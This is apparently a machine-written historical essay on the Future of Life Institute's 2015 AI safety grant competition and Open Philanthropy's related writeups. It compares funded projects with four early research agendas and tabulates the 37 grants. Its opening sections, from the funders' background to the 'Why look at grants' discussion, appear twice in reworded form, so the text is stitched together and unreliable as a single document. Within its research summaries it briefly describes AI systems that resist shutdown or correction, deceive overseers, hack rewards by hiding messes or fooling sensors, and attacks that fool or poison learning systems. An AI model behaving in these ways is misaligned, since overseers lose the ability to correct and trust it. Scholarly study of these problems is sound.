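# What early AI safety grants and funders' writeups show about the problems people had considered (2015–2016)

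## The two funders and the question their records raise

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. The field was very small in 2015, when two funders, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Open Philanthropy Project, began to put larger sums into it. Their public records consist of a call for proposals, a list of winners with project summaries, and long explanations of their funding decisions. Only a few documents at the time set out what AI safety researchers ought to study. A historian can ask whether the grants reveal problems that those documents missed, or show only which problems attracted money.

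### Who the funders were

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in 2014 in the Boston area. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and its co-founders included Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded Skype. It was small, and its wide interests included nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Tegmark described the team as almost all volunteers in *Making a Difference*, FLI's annual report for 2015. FLI spent $2.9 million that year, most of it on first instalments of the AI grants.

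Open Philanthropy had far more money behind it. It started as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became an independent organisation in June 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion in total (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Everything it published in 2015 and 2016 appeared under the old name, which is clearer for that period.

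Open Philanthropy had a lot of money but few staff. Holden Karnofsky, a GiveWell co-founder who helped run the project, counted six people who, at the start of 2015, spent more than half their time on it. None of them worked only on AI. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, he described a year spent mostly on hiring.

The field these two organisations entered was smaller still. In August 2015 GiveWell published the partnership's first overview of the subject, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which lists five institutes then working on risks from AI. Three, including FLI, were too new to have a budget figure. The other two were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mathematical research on smarter-than-human AI and took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had a budget of about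 £700,000 in 2013. Both figures are roughly $1 million a year.

In 2015, FLI awarded $7.1 million for projects lasting up to three years, through a competition run largely by volunteers. Spread evenly over three years, that is about $2.4 million a year, slightly more than the combined annual budgets of the field's two established institutes. The comparison is rough because it leaves out relevant work in university departments and company laboratories, and because some of FLI's money went to MIRI and Oxford.

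### From Puerto Rico to the posts of May 2016

The sequence starts with a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it and 79 people came. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), lists sessions on AI and the economy, on how and when human-level AI might arrive, on law and ethics, and on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI might rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The speakers in the session on the intelligence explosion included Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared the year before. FLI kept journalists out and nobody could share another person's remarks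 without permission, so most of what people said is lost.

The meeting led to an open letter, a document of research priorities and a donation. The letter, which over 8,600 people signed, called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reported that Musk gave FLI $10 million on 15 January for a worldwide research programme. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge centre that Musk advised, announced the same day that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy (CSER, 2015).

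FLI issued its call for proposals within the month. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million, a first wave of Musk's gift, to researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions. Short proposals were due on 1 March and full proposals, by invitation, on 17 May. About 300 researchers and groups applied, requesting a total of $105 million. On 1 July FLI named 37 winners, about one in eight applicants. It could fund roughly 7% of the amount requested. The awards ran from $20,000, for a project on teaching AI systems human-like concepts, to $1.5 million, for a research centre under Bostrom. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* described the winners as working in "computer science, law, policy, economics, and other fields".

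Open Philanthropy began looking into AI risk in 2014, paused when it heard that FLI was planning a conference, and sent two people to San Juan. In an update the following March, it called the conference "a major update" to its thinking. At that point it ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks and placed AI in a lower group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. It hesitated to prioritize AI partly because it could not tell what Musk's $10 million would leave for another funder to do.

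Open Philanthropy's staff followed the competition, read first-round applications, and concluded that FLI would have to turn down promising ones. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and after sitting in on the final panel meeting in late June they settled on $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to fund the extra projects and also saw a less tangible value in supporting the field's first formal call for proposals. Good Ventures' own entry for the grant, *Future of Life Institute*, is dated August 2015, a month after FLI announced the winners.

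On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority that year. He introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and estimated at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years. His companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, made the case for acting on that estimate. Open Philanthropy judged causes by how important they were, how much other people neglected them, and whether money could achieve anything. Karnofsky thought AI risk did well enough on all three to deserve a larger bet than any other cause that year, mainly in senior staff time. He was not sure Open Philanthropy would find many large grants worth making that year.

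Musk, meanwhile, had turned to OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size focused on the subject. Daniel Dewey, whom Open Philanthropy hired to work on AI full-time, had helped FLI run the 2015 competition.

### Agendas, calls, portfolios and writeups

Four kinds of text matter in what follows, and they came about in different ways.

A research agenda lists problems its authors think researchers should work on. The priorities document from Puerto Rico is one, and MIRI had published another. Agendas take little effort to write and don't commit anyone to anything, and someone can list a problem without knowing how to begin on it.

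A request for proposals, or RFP, is a funder's public call for applications, with a list of eligible topics and the criteria for judging them. FLI's RFP excluded work whose only aim was to make AI more capable, and its sample topics ranged from proving software correct to banning some autonomous weapons. Much of it resembles a research agenda, but applicants want the money, so they write their proposals to fit the RFP.

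A portfolio is the set of projects a funder paid for in a given programme or period. FLI's portfolio for 2015 is the 37 winners. Researchers decided whether to apply and reviewers decided whom to fund, but nobody designed the resulting portfolio as a statement about the field.

A writeup explains a funder's view of a cause or its reasons for a grant. Open Philanthropy published writeups as a matter of policy, and they can be surprisingly frank. In the reservations section of its writeup on the FLI grant, Open Philanthropy complained that the first round had "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than FLI's estimate had led it to expect. People who write agendas rarely have any reason to publish such complaints. However, FLI's staff reviewed the page before publication, so it may be less frank than it would otherwise have been.

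### Why look at grants at all?

A grant competition gives a broader view of what worried people about AI safety in 2015 than the research agendas do. The agendas are short and were written by a few people, who often knew one another and shared a picture of the problem, so anything they all overlooked would be missing. In the competition, some 300 applicants, many of whom never wrote an agenda, each had to name a problem and say what they would do about it. They came from law and economics as well as computer science.

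On a hopeful reading of the funding record, grants show problems that the agendas left out, and there is decent evidence for this. FLI told applicants that its sample topics were "very incomplete" and that any project to make AI more robust or beneficial could qualify, even if its subject wasn't listed. It also asked for research that ordinary funders would be unlikely to support. Open Philanthropy, which saw the applications, found them diverse, both compared with one another and compared with earlier work on AI safety. One winner, Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, received $200,000 to study threats that AI poses to the financial system. Finance appears nowhere among FLI's sample topics, so this problem seems to have come from an applicant.

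A sceptic will answer that the record shows only which concerns applicants thought they could get funded and which ones funders were willing to support. FLI suggested topics to applicants by publishing the priorities document alongside the RFP and pointing them to a longer survey of research questions. It also said in advance roughly how it would divide the money: half for computer science, a fifth for policy, and the rest split equally between education and a combined category of law, ethics and economics. Michael Webb of Stanford won a grant to study how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial, but he may have chosen that topic more because the RFP listed labour-market policy than because of his own independent worries. The winners were also more closely connected than the number of applicants suggests. FLI's caption to the group photograph from Puerto Rico names 13 of the 37 people who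 went on to lead winning projects.

A proposal also doesn't always show what its author was worried about. Researchers have existing programmes to fund, and a new source of money gives them a reason to describe an old project in new words. This need not be dishonest, since plenty of work on reliable software does bear on AI safety. But after the projects had run for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address" safety while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. It did not say which projects it meant.

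The portfolio also leaves out more than 250 applications that FLI turned down or lost, and Open Philanthropy could not share the rejected ones. It did report that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, and it thought this might help explain why the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. Small budgets and long application forms could therefore explain the gap, rather than AI safety researchers in 2015 not thinking much about deep learning.

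I find the sceptic's case much stronger against some inferences than others.

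## The two funders and the question their records raise

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. In 2015 it was a very small field. That year two funders, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Open Philanthropy Project, began to put larger sums into it. Their public records include a call for proposals, a list of the winners with project summaries, and long explanations of why the money went where it did. Only a few documents at the time set out what AI safety researchers ought to study. The funders' records raise the question of whether the grants reveal problems that those documents left out or show only which problems attracted money.

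### Who the funders were

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in 2014 in the Boston area. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and its co-founders included Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded Skype. FLI was small, and its interests included nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. In its 2015 annual report, *Making a Difference*, Tegmark described the team as almost all volunteers. FLI spent $2.9 million that year, most of it on first instalments of the AI grants.

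Open Philanthropy had far more money behind it. It started as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became an independent organisation in June 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said that year that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The old name is clearer for 2015 and 2016 because the organisation published everything under it in those years.

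Open Philanthropy had a lot of money but few staff. Holden Karnofsky, a GiveWell co-founder who helped run the project, counted six people who spent more than half their time on it at the start of 2015. None of them worked only on AI. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, he described a year spent mostly on hiring.

The field these two organisations entered was smaller still. In August 2015 GiveWell published the partnership's first overview of the subject, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which lists five institutes then working on risks from AI. Three, including FLI, were too new to have a budget figure. The other two were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mathematical research on smarter-than-human AI and took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had a budget of about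 £700,000 in 2013. That comes to roughly $1 million a year each.

FLI's 2015 grant competition, run largely by volunteers, awarded $7.1 million for projects lasting up to three years. Spread evenly over three years, that is about $2.4 million a year, about as much as the combined budgets of the two institutes that made up the established part of the field. The comparison is rough because it leaves out relevant work in university departments and company laboratories, and because some of FLI's money went to MIRI and to Oxford.

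### From Puerto Rico to the posts of May 2016

The sequence starts with a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it and 79 people came. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), includes the programme. There were sessions on AI and the economy, on how and when human-level AI might arrive, on law and ethics, and on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI might rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. The organising committee included three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Elon Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, as did Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared the year before. FLI kept journalists out, and nobody could share another person's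 remarks without permission, so little of what people said is public.

The meeting led to an open letter, a document of research priorities and a donation. The letter, which over 8,600 people signed, called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Siegel (2015) reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* that Musk gave FLI $10 million on 15 January for a worldwide research programme. The same day, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015), which Musk advised, announced that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy.

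The Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued its call for proposals within the month. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million, the first part of Musk's gift, to researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions. Short proposals were due on 1 March, and applicants invited to continue had until 17 May to submit full ones. FLI counted about 300 applicants, who requested $105 million in total. On 1 July it named 37 winners, about one applicant in eight, and it could pay for roughly seven cents of every dollar requested. The awards ranged from $20,000, for a project on teaching AI systems human-like concepts, to $1.5 million, for a research centre under Bostrom. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* described the winners as working in "computer science, law, policy, economics, and other fields".

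Open Philanthropy began looking into AI risk in 2014, then paused when it heard that FLI was planning a conference. It sent two people to the conference in San Juan, and in March 2015 it called the event "a major update" to its thinking. Biosecurity was still its top priority among global catastrophic risks, and it placed AI in a lower group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. It hesitated partly because Musk was giving $10 million, and it could not tell what would be left for another funder to do.

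So Open Philanthropy followed the competition. Its staff read the first-round applications and concluded that FLI would have to turn down promising ones. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and after sitting in on the final panel meeting in late June they settled on $1,186,000, about a sixth of the eventual total. Open Philanthropy wrote that it made the grant both to fund the extra projects and for the less tangible value of supporting the field's first formal call for proposals. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*, the foundation's own entry for the grant, is dated August 2015, a month after FLI announced the winners.

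On 6 May 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority that year. He introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put the chance of it within 20 years at 10% or more. His companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, argued for acting on that estimate. Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, how neglected they were, and whether money could achieve anything. Karnofsky thought AI risk did well enough on these tests to deserve a larger commitment than any other cause that year, mainly of senior staff time. He was not sure Open Philanthropy would find many large grants worth making that year.

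Musk had turned to OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of comparable size focused on the subject. Daniel Dewey, whom Open Philanthropy hired to work on AI full-time, had helped FLI run the 2015 competition.

### Agendas, calls, portfolios and writeups

The record of these two years comes in four forms, and they came about in different ways.

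A research agenda lists problems its writers think researchers should work on. The priorities document from Puerto Rico is one, and MIRI had published another. Writing an agenda takes little effort and commits nobody to anything, and someone can list a problem without knowing how to begin on it.

A request for proposals (RFP) is a funder's public call for applications, stating which topics are eligible and how the funder will judge them. FLI's RFP ruled out work whose only aim was to make AI more capable, and gave sample topics ranging from proving software correct to banning some autonomous weapons. Much of it could pass for a research agenda, but people who answer an RFP tailor their proposals to win funding.

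A portfolio is the set of projects a funder paid for in a given programme or period. FLI's 2015 portfolio is the 37 winning projects. It reflects which researchers chose to apply and whom the reviewers chose to fund, and nobody designed it as a statement about the field.

A writeup is a text in which a funder explains its view of a cause or its reasons for a grant. Open Philanthropy's can be surprisingly frank. The one on the FLI grant has a section of reservations, in which Open Philanthropy complained that the first round held "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than FLI's figures had led it to expect. Authors of agendas rarely have any reason to put that sort of thing in print. (FLI's staff did review the page before it went up.)

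### Why look at grants at all?

A grant competition can show a wider range of the problems that worried people in AI safety in 2015 than the research agendas can. The agendas are short, and a few people wrote them, often people who knew one another and shared a picture of the problem. Anything they all overlooked is missing from the agendas. The competition drew some 300 applicants, from law and economics as well as computer science, and each had to name a problem and explain what they would do about it. Most of them had no part in writing any agenda.

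That is why one might hope that the grants show problems the agendas left out, and there is decent evidence that they do. FLI told applicants that its list of sample topics was "very incomplete" and that any project to make AI more robust or beneficial could qualify. It also asked for research that ordinary funders would be unlikely to support. Open Philanthropy, which saw the applications, found them different from one another and from earlier work on AI safety. One winner, Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, received $200,000 to study threats that AI poses to the financial system. Finance is not among the RFP's sample topics, so this problem seems to have come from an applicant.

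A sceptic will answer that the record shows only which ideas applicants could persuade funders to support. FLI steered applicants by publishing the priorities document alongside the RFP and pointing them to a longer survey of research questions. It also said in advance roughly how it would divide the money, with half for computer science, a fifth for policy, and the rest shared equally between education and a combined category of law, ethics and economics. Michael Webb of Stanford won a grant to study how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial, but labour-market policy was already on FLI's list, so the grant is weak evidence that the idea came from Webb. The winners were also more closely connected than the number of applicants suggests. FLI's caption to the group photograph from Puerto Rico lists 13 of the 37 people who later led winning projects.

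A proposal is also not always a good guide to what its author was worried about. Researchers have existing programmes to keep going, and a new source of funding gives them a reason to describe an old project in new words. This need not be dishonest, since plenty of work on reliable software does bear on AI safety. But after the projects had run for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become more concerned about proposals that "nominally address" safety while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. It did not name the projects it meant.

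The portfolio leaves out more than 250 applications that failed or dropped out. Open Philanthropy could not share the rejected ones, but it reported that some strong proposals from leading institutions had been withdrawn between rounds. It thought pressure on budgets might partly explain why the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in AI. A reader who had only the list of winners might conclude that AI safety researchers in 2015 were not thinking much about deep learning, when the gap could instead be due to small grants and long application forms.

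The hopeful reader and the sceptic agree that a funded proposal shows at least one person had thought of its problem by the spring of 2015, whatever led that person to write it down. They disagree about whether the agendas had missed the problem, which is easy to get wrong, as Wellman's project shows. The RFP's sample topics don't include finance, but the programme for the last morning in Puerto Rico had already raised the legal framework for financial systems, two months before the first proposals were due. Whether the project counts as new depends on which documents one compares it with and how close a match one requires.

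## What counts as a considered problem and what counts as an omission

The priorities document from Puerto Rico, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), also mentions finance. It lists finance and insurance among the markets that AI could disrupt by learning to predict how people and markets behave. Wellman's project is about trading programs making markets unstable. Whether the document covers that problem depends on what it takes for a document to include a problem. Readers who agree on the facts could still disagree, because some would count any discussion of AI and finance, while others would treat AI upending an industry and AI crashing a market as separate problems.

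### The traces a problem leaves

A problem can leave a trace at seven stages. Someone thinks of it, and someone mentions it in passing, perhaps in a paper about something else. A research agenda lists it as a problem to work on. A researcher proposes a project on it, a funder pays for the project, and the researcher does the work and then publishes it. A problem counts as considered if there is evidence, even just a footnote, that someone in the field thought about it at the time, whether or not it got any further.

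The evidence is incomplete because rejected proposals are private and ideas that nobody recorded are lost. Funded projects have public summaries, but these describe what each team planned to do in 2015, which may differ from what it did.

Problems also skip stages or reach them out of order. One example is safe exploration, the problem of letting a learning system try new actions without doing something disastrous. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it among their five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and called it arguably the most studied of them. They cited a 2012 paper with "safe exploration" in its title, but neither of the two agendas that existed when FLI's applicants were writing their first proposals included the problem. Researchers had published on it for years before it reached an agenda of this kind.

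Authors can also know a problem well and leave it out on purpose. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, their agenda for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called program verification (proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires) "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable software. They left it out mainly because many people were already studying it. Someone who read only the table of contents might conclude that MIRI had overlooked it. They also warned that total control over a superintelligent system could put unprecedented power in the hands of a few people, but largely set the philosophical questions aside.

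Sometimes a problem appears on a research agenda before much work has been done on it. Russell and colleagues recommended studying how a machine's learned versions of human concepts would carry over to radically new situations, and noted that there had been little work on this question.

"They had not considered it" and "no agenda listed it" are different claims. Establishing the first would require knowing everything those people thought about, and a single old email could refute it. Anyone who has the agendas can check the second in an afternoon. It is easy to establish only the second and then write as if one had established the first.

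Whether a problem counts as considered also depends on who belongs to "the field". Computer security researchers were publishing on attacks against learning systems by 2010. If the field means the small group of people who worried about advanced AI, a paper by outsiders shows nothing about what that group had considered until someone in the group cites it. The citation shows that this person had considered the problem, though it may show very little about how seriously they took it.

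### The four agendas

A problem counts as an omission if it does not appear in any of four agendas, two by MIRI and two by other groups.

MIRI published the earliest of them on 23 December 2014, with a short blog post, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein start from a system smarter than any human and ask how anyone could be confident that it would do what people want. Four of their six topics are about reasoning:

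- **Realistic world models:** how an agent can learn about a world that it is itself part of.
- **Decision theory:** how a deterministic program should work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how to reason about facts that follow from what one knows but take too long to compute.
- **Vingean reflection:** how to trust a more intelligent successor when one cannot predict its every move.

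The other two topics are error tolerance, which includes building a system that does not resist correction or shutdown, and value learning, which means getting a system to learn what people want. Within the six topics, the authors label fourteen technical problems and one philosophical problem, which is how to act when unsure what is right. They chose topics where they thought progress was possible straight away, that few others were studying, and that would help specifically with making systems safe.

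Russell and colleagues cover far more topics. Their document dates from January 2015, and *AI Magazine* published it later that year. The 2016 date comes from a reposted copy. The short-term half starts with economics: which jobs AI will automate and when, which markets it will disrupt, what policies could help the people who lose out, and whether measures such as GDP will still be useful. It then turns to law and ethics, covering liability for autonomous vehicles and the choices they should make, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional duties of computer scientists.

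The computer science part has four headings. Verification covers whether a system meets its formal requirements, and validity covers whether a system that meets them behaves well. Russell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It could meet that requirement perfectly by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt, over and over. Security is about stopping unauthorized people from manipulating a system, and control is about keeping humans able to step in once it is running. The long-term half of the document applies the same four headings to AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, and adds topics such as containers for dangerous systems and systems that avoid being switched off.

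In June 2016 Amodei and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain or OpenAI, wrote much more narrowly about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. They illustrated all five of their problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean (negative side effects), or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one (reward hacking). It has to tell rubbish from lost property without asking the staff every time (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

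MIRI's second agenda came out the same year and was about machine learning. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight topics:

- noticing when the training data leave a case ambiguous
- imitating humans reliably
- helping a human overseer to judge the system's work
- pursuing goals in the world, when fooling the sensors would be easier
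- learning concepts that exclude odd edge cases
- limiting side effects
- stopping once a goal is pretty well achieved
- removing the incentives to deceive people or compete for resources

The four lists overlap more than their wording suggests. Taylor and colleagues wrote that their "inductive ambiguity identification" and the distributional shift of *Concrete Problems* involve the same underlying technical challenge. The problem of keeping a system's impact small is called "domesticity" in MIRI's first agenda, "negative side effects" in *Concrete Problems* and "impact measures" in MIRI's second agenda. A reader who searched for only one of these phrases would wrongly conclude that some of the lists omit the problem. Some problems with similar names do differ, however. Scalable oversight deals with human feedback that is impractical to give often, while the "informed oversight" of Taylor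 and colleagues deals with a system that may be deceiving its overseer, even if feedback is easy to give.

The set also has to specify versions. MIRI later retitled its first agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and Soares and Fallenstein changed the heading "The Value Learning Problem" to "Value Specification" and reorganised the closing discussion. Taylor and colleagues cite the new title with the old date of 2014, so two people who refer to "MIRI's 2014 agenda" may be reading different texts. The set includes the original because that version existed before FLI's competition. It excludes the six supporting papers that MIRI lists on a web page with the new title, because each goes deeper into a topic that the agenda already lists.

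### How the verdict changes with the set and the grain

Russell and colleagues' first item under law and ethics is who pays when a self-driving car kills someone. If self-driving cars halved the 40,000 or so annual US traffic deaths, they remark, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. Amodei and colleagues don't discuss liability. They come closest in a line about policy, where they ask how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning.

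Liability law is therefore an omission from *Concrete Problems*, but not from any set of documents that includes *Research Priorities*. MIRI's agendas don't cover law either, so *Research Priorities* is the only one of the four documents that does. Anyone who left it out, perhaps on the reasonable ground that AI safety is a technical field, would greatly overestimate how original FLI's legal grants were.

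Whether a problem counts as an omission also depends on the date. Safe exploration was an omission when FLI's applicants were writing in early 2015, but no longer was by the summer of 2016. A grant made in July 2015 should be compared with the two agendas that already existed. The later two can show whether agenda writers had since added the missing problems.

Adding documents to the set can also make omissions disappear. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the longer text FLI pointed applicants to, discusses whether current antitrust law can cope with an economy dominated by software, which none of the four agendas raises. The survey fits better with the RFP, as evidence of what applicants had been given to read, because FLI wrote it largely as a source of suggestions for them. Still, there is a case for including it with the agendas, since it is long and detailed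 and was available to every applicant. A topic that counts as an omission only because the survey is excluded is therefore a weak example of something everyone had missed.

The survey acknowledged that it had probably left out important questions, and it invited applicants to suggest topics "we didn't think of". Russell et al. and Taylor et al. also warned that their lists were incomplete. A problem's absence from one of these lists is therefore weak evidence that the researchers were unaware of it.

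Whether a problem counts as considered or omitted also depends on how finely one divides problems up. Russell and colleagues, for example, define security as preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties", which could cover any attack on any AI system. Their discussion is narrower, covering software flaws like the Heartbleed bug, the use of machine learning to detect intrusions and malware, and how networked systems should decide what to trust. They don't discuss attacks on the learning itself, in which someone designs an input to fool a trained system or corrupts the data it learns from. The Future of Life Institute's RFP gave the same definition without the discussion, so an applicant could easily have read it broadly.

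### A coding rule

Two people who code a topic separately should get the same answer. The following rule is meant to make that likely.

1. Before opening the agendas, write one sentence that states what goes wrong and how. For a grant, base it on the project's own summary.
2. Read the main text and footnotes of each agenda. Ignore the bibliography and the acknowledgements.
3. Code the topic as **listed** if the authors, in setting out the research they recommend, give the problem its own heading or item, or propose work on it under a broader heading. It may have a different name.
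4. Code it as **mentioned** if the problem appears anywhere else. That includes a section on related work, an example that illustrates some other problem, and an explanation of why the authors left it out.
5. Otherwise code it as **absent**. A heading broad enough to include the problem does not count unless the text describes the problem itself.

A topic is an omission if it is absent from every agenda in the set. Anyone who codes a topic as listed or mentioned must cite the passage. If two readers disagree after that, the higher code is used. This rule makes omissions harder to find, which is the safer error because the claim being tested is that grants reveal them.

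In a section on related efforts, Amodei and colleagues give one line each to privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, and add that research on these topics is urgent and promising. One could fairly code these topics as "listed" rather than "mentioned", but under either code they are not omissions.

The sentence in step 1 is a bigger worry, because a narrow enough sentence will make almost anything count as an omission. The best protection is to write a second, broader sentence and code that too. If only the narrow version is absent, the agendas covered the general area but not the detail, which is a much smaller finding.

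### Two grants under the rule

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* includes a project on what its researchers called "the liability problem". They argued that current law has trouble with autonomous systems because the people who build and deploy them may be unable to predict what they will do, and the systems themselves are not proper legal agents. For coding, the problem might be written as "An autonomous system causes harm, and the law has no good way to decide who is responsible."

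Of the four agendas, only the one by Russell and colleagues lists this problem. Their item is about vehicles, while the project also covers things like online shopping assistants. But under the same item they ask whether legal questions about AI in general need separate treatment, and under their item on weapons they ask how liability can stay with specific people. The project's subject therefore counts as "listed" rather than as an omission.

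The second grant is harder. The Future of Life Institute paid for software tools to test how well learning systems withstand attackers. The project summary describes attacks that evade a trained model and attacks that manipulate the training data "to poison learning". Each kind needs its own sentence, and a third, broader sentence covers attacks on AI systems in general.

| What goes wrong | Soares and Fallenstein | Russell and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
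|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker manipulates an AI system | Absent | Listed | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| An attacker designs an input that fools a trained system | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| An attacker corrupts the data a system learns from | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The mentions are brief. *Concrete Problems* has a footnote about a criminal trying to fool a face recognition system. Taylor and colleagues give spammers who change their messages to get past filters as an example of data that differ from the training data. In its discussion of reward hacking, *Concrete Problems* also covers inputs that fool neural networks, but the worry there is that an AI system will exploit errors in its own reward function. No outside attacker is involved, so the passage doesn't match the second sentence.

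When problems are divided most finely, then, the grant included one that all four agendas omitted. The applicants had considered it, and so had somebody working on *Concrete Problems*, at least briefly. That paper's line on security cites a 2015 paper by Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu whose title refers to "Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners".

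## What the 37 funded projects set out to study

One small grant of the 37 funded the security tools. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed them all in its annual report for 2015, with a lead investigator, title and amount for each. Thirty-two were project grants, one funded a research centre, and four funded conferences and education. FLI didn't sort the 32 projects by topic, so the table below groups them using the teams' own summaries. Some projects could fit in more than one row.

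| Topic | Grants | Sum | Share | Lead investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what people want | 5 | $739,689 | 11% | Russell, Evans, Ouyang, Christiano, Sotala |
| Robustness, failure detection and security | 5 | $809,581 | 12% | Liang, Dietterich, Ziebart, Li, Rubinstein |
| Verification and certified inference | 3 | $550,813 | 8% | Ermon, Platzer, Aiken |
| Self-modification, correction and stable goals | 4 | $581,800 | 9% | Fallenstein, Steunebrink, Herd, Ramana Kumar |
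| Explanation | 1 | $200,000 | 3% | Veloso |
| Machine ethics | 3 | $675,000 | 10% | Rossi, Conitzer, Weld |
| Many AI systems interacting | 3 | $450,000 | 7% | Parkes, Wellman, Weller |
| Law, weapons, labour and research ethics | 4 | $455,210 | 7% | Roff, Wooldridge, Asaro, Webb |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $293,930 | 4% | Cotton-Barratt, Baum, Grace, Selman |
| Policy centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% | Bostrom |
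| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | Wallach, Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% | |

Most of the projects were small, with a median grant of about $130,000. Bostrom's centre received more than four times as much as the largest project.

### Gaps and conflicts in the record

The listed amounts add up to $6,704,830, but the same annual report puts the total at $7.1 million on one page and $7 million on another. FLI's web page for the programme gives $6.5 million. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, wrote "about $7M", which is fair rounding. The $11 million in the headline of FLI's announcement seems to include money FLI had not yet awarded, since Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, mentions a remaining $4 million for later work.

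The other two figures are harder to explain. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to $7,186,000, so the $7.1 million may be roughly the money available rather than the total awarded, but that is a guess. The $6.5 million doesn't match any obvious part of the list. For example, leaving out the conference and education grants gives about $6.26 million.

The listed amounts are also recommendations. FLI advised a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which made the grants, and later instalments depended on a project's progress, so what a team eventually received may differ from the list. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, confirmed the listed grant of $49,310 at the time. The percentages here use the listed sum, which differs from $7.1 million by only about 6%.

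A second flaw, which could mislead people more, is that the Future of Life Institute's programme page omits the abstracts for three of the 37 projects: Platzer's, Roff's and Rossi's. The page prints abstracts without names, but matching them to the titles identifies the other 34 projects. The institute's July 2015 announcement includes all 37 summaries.

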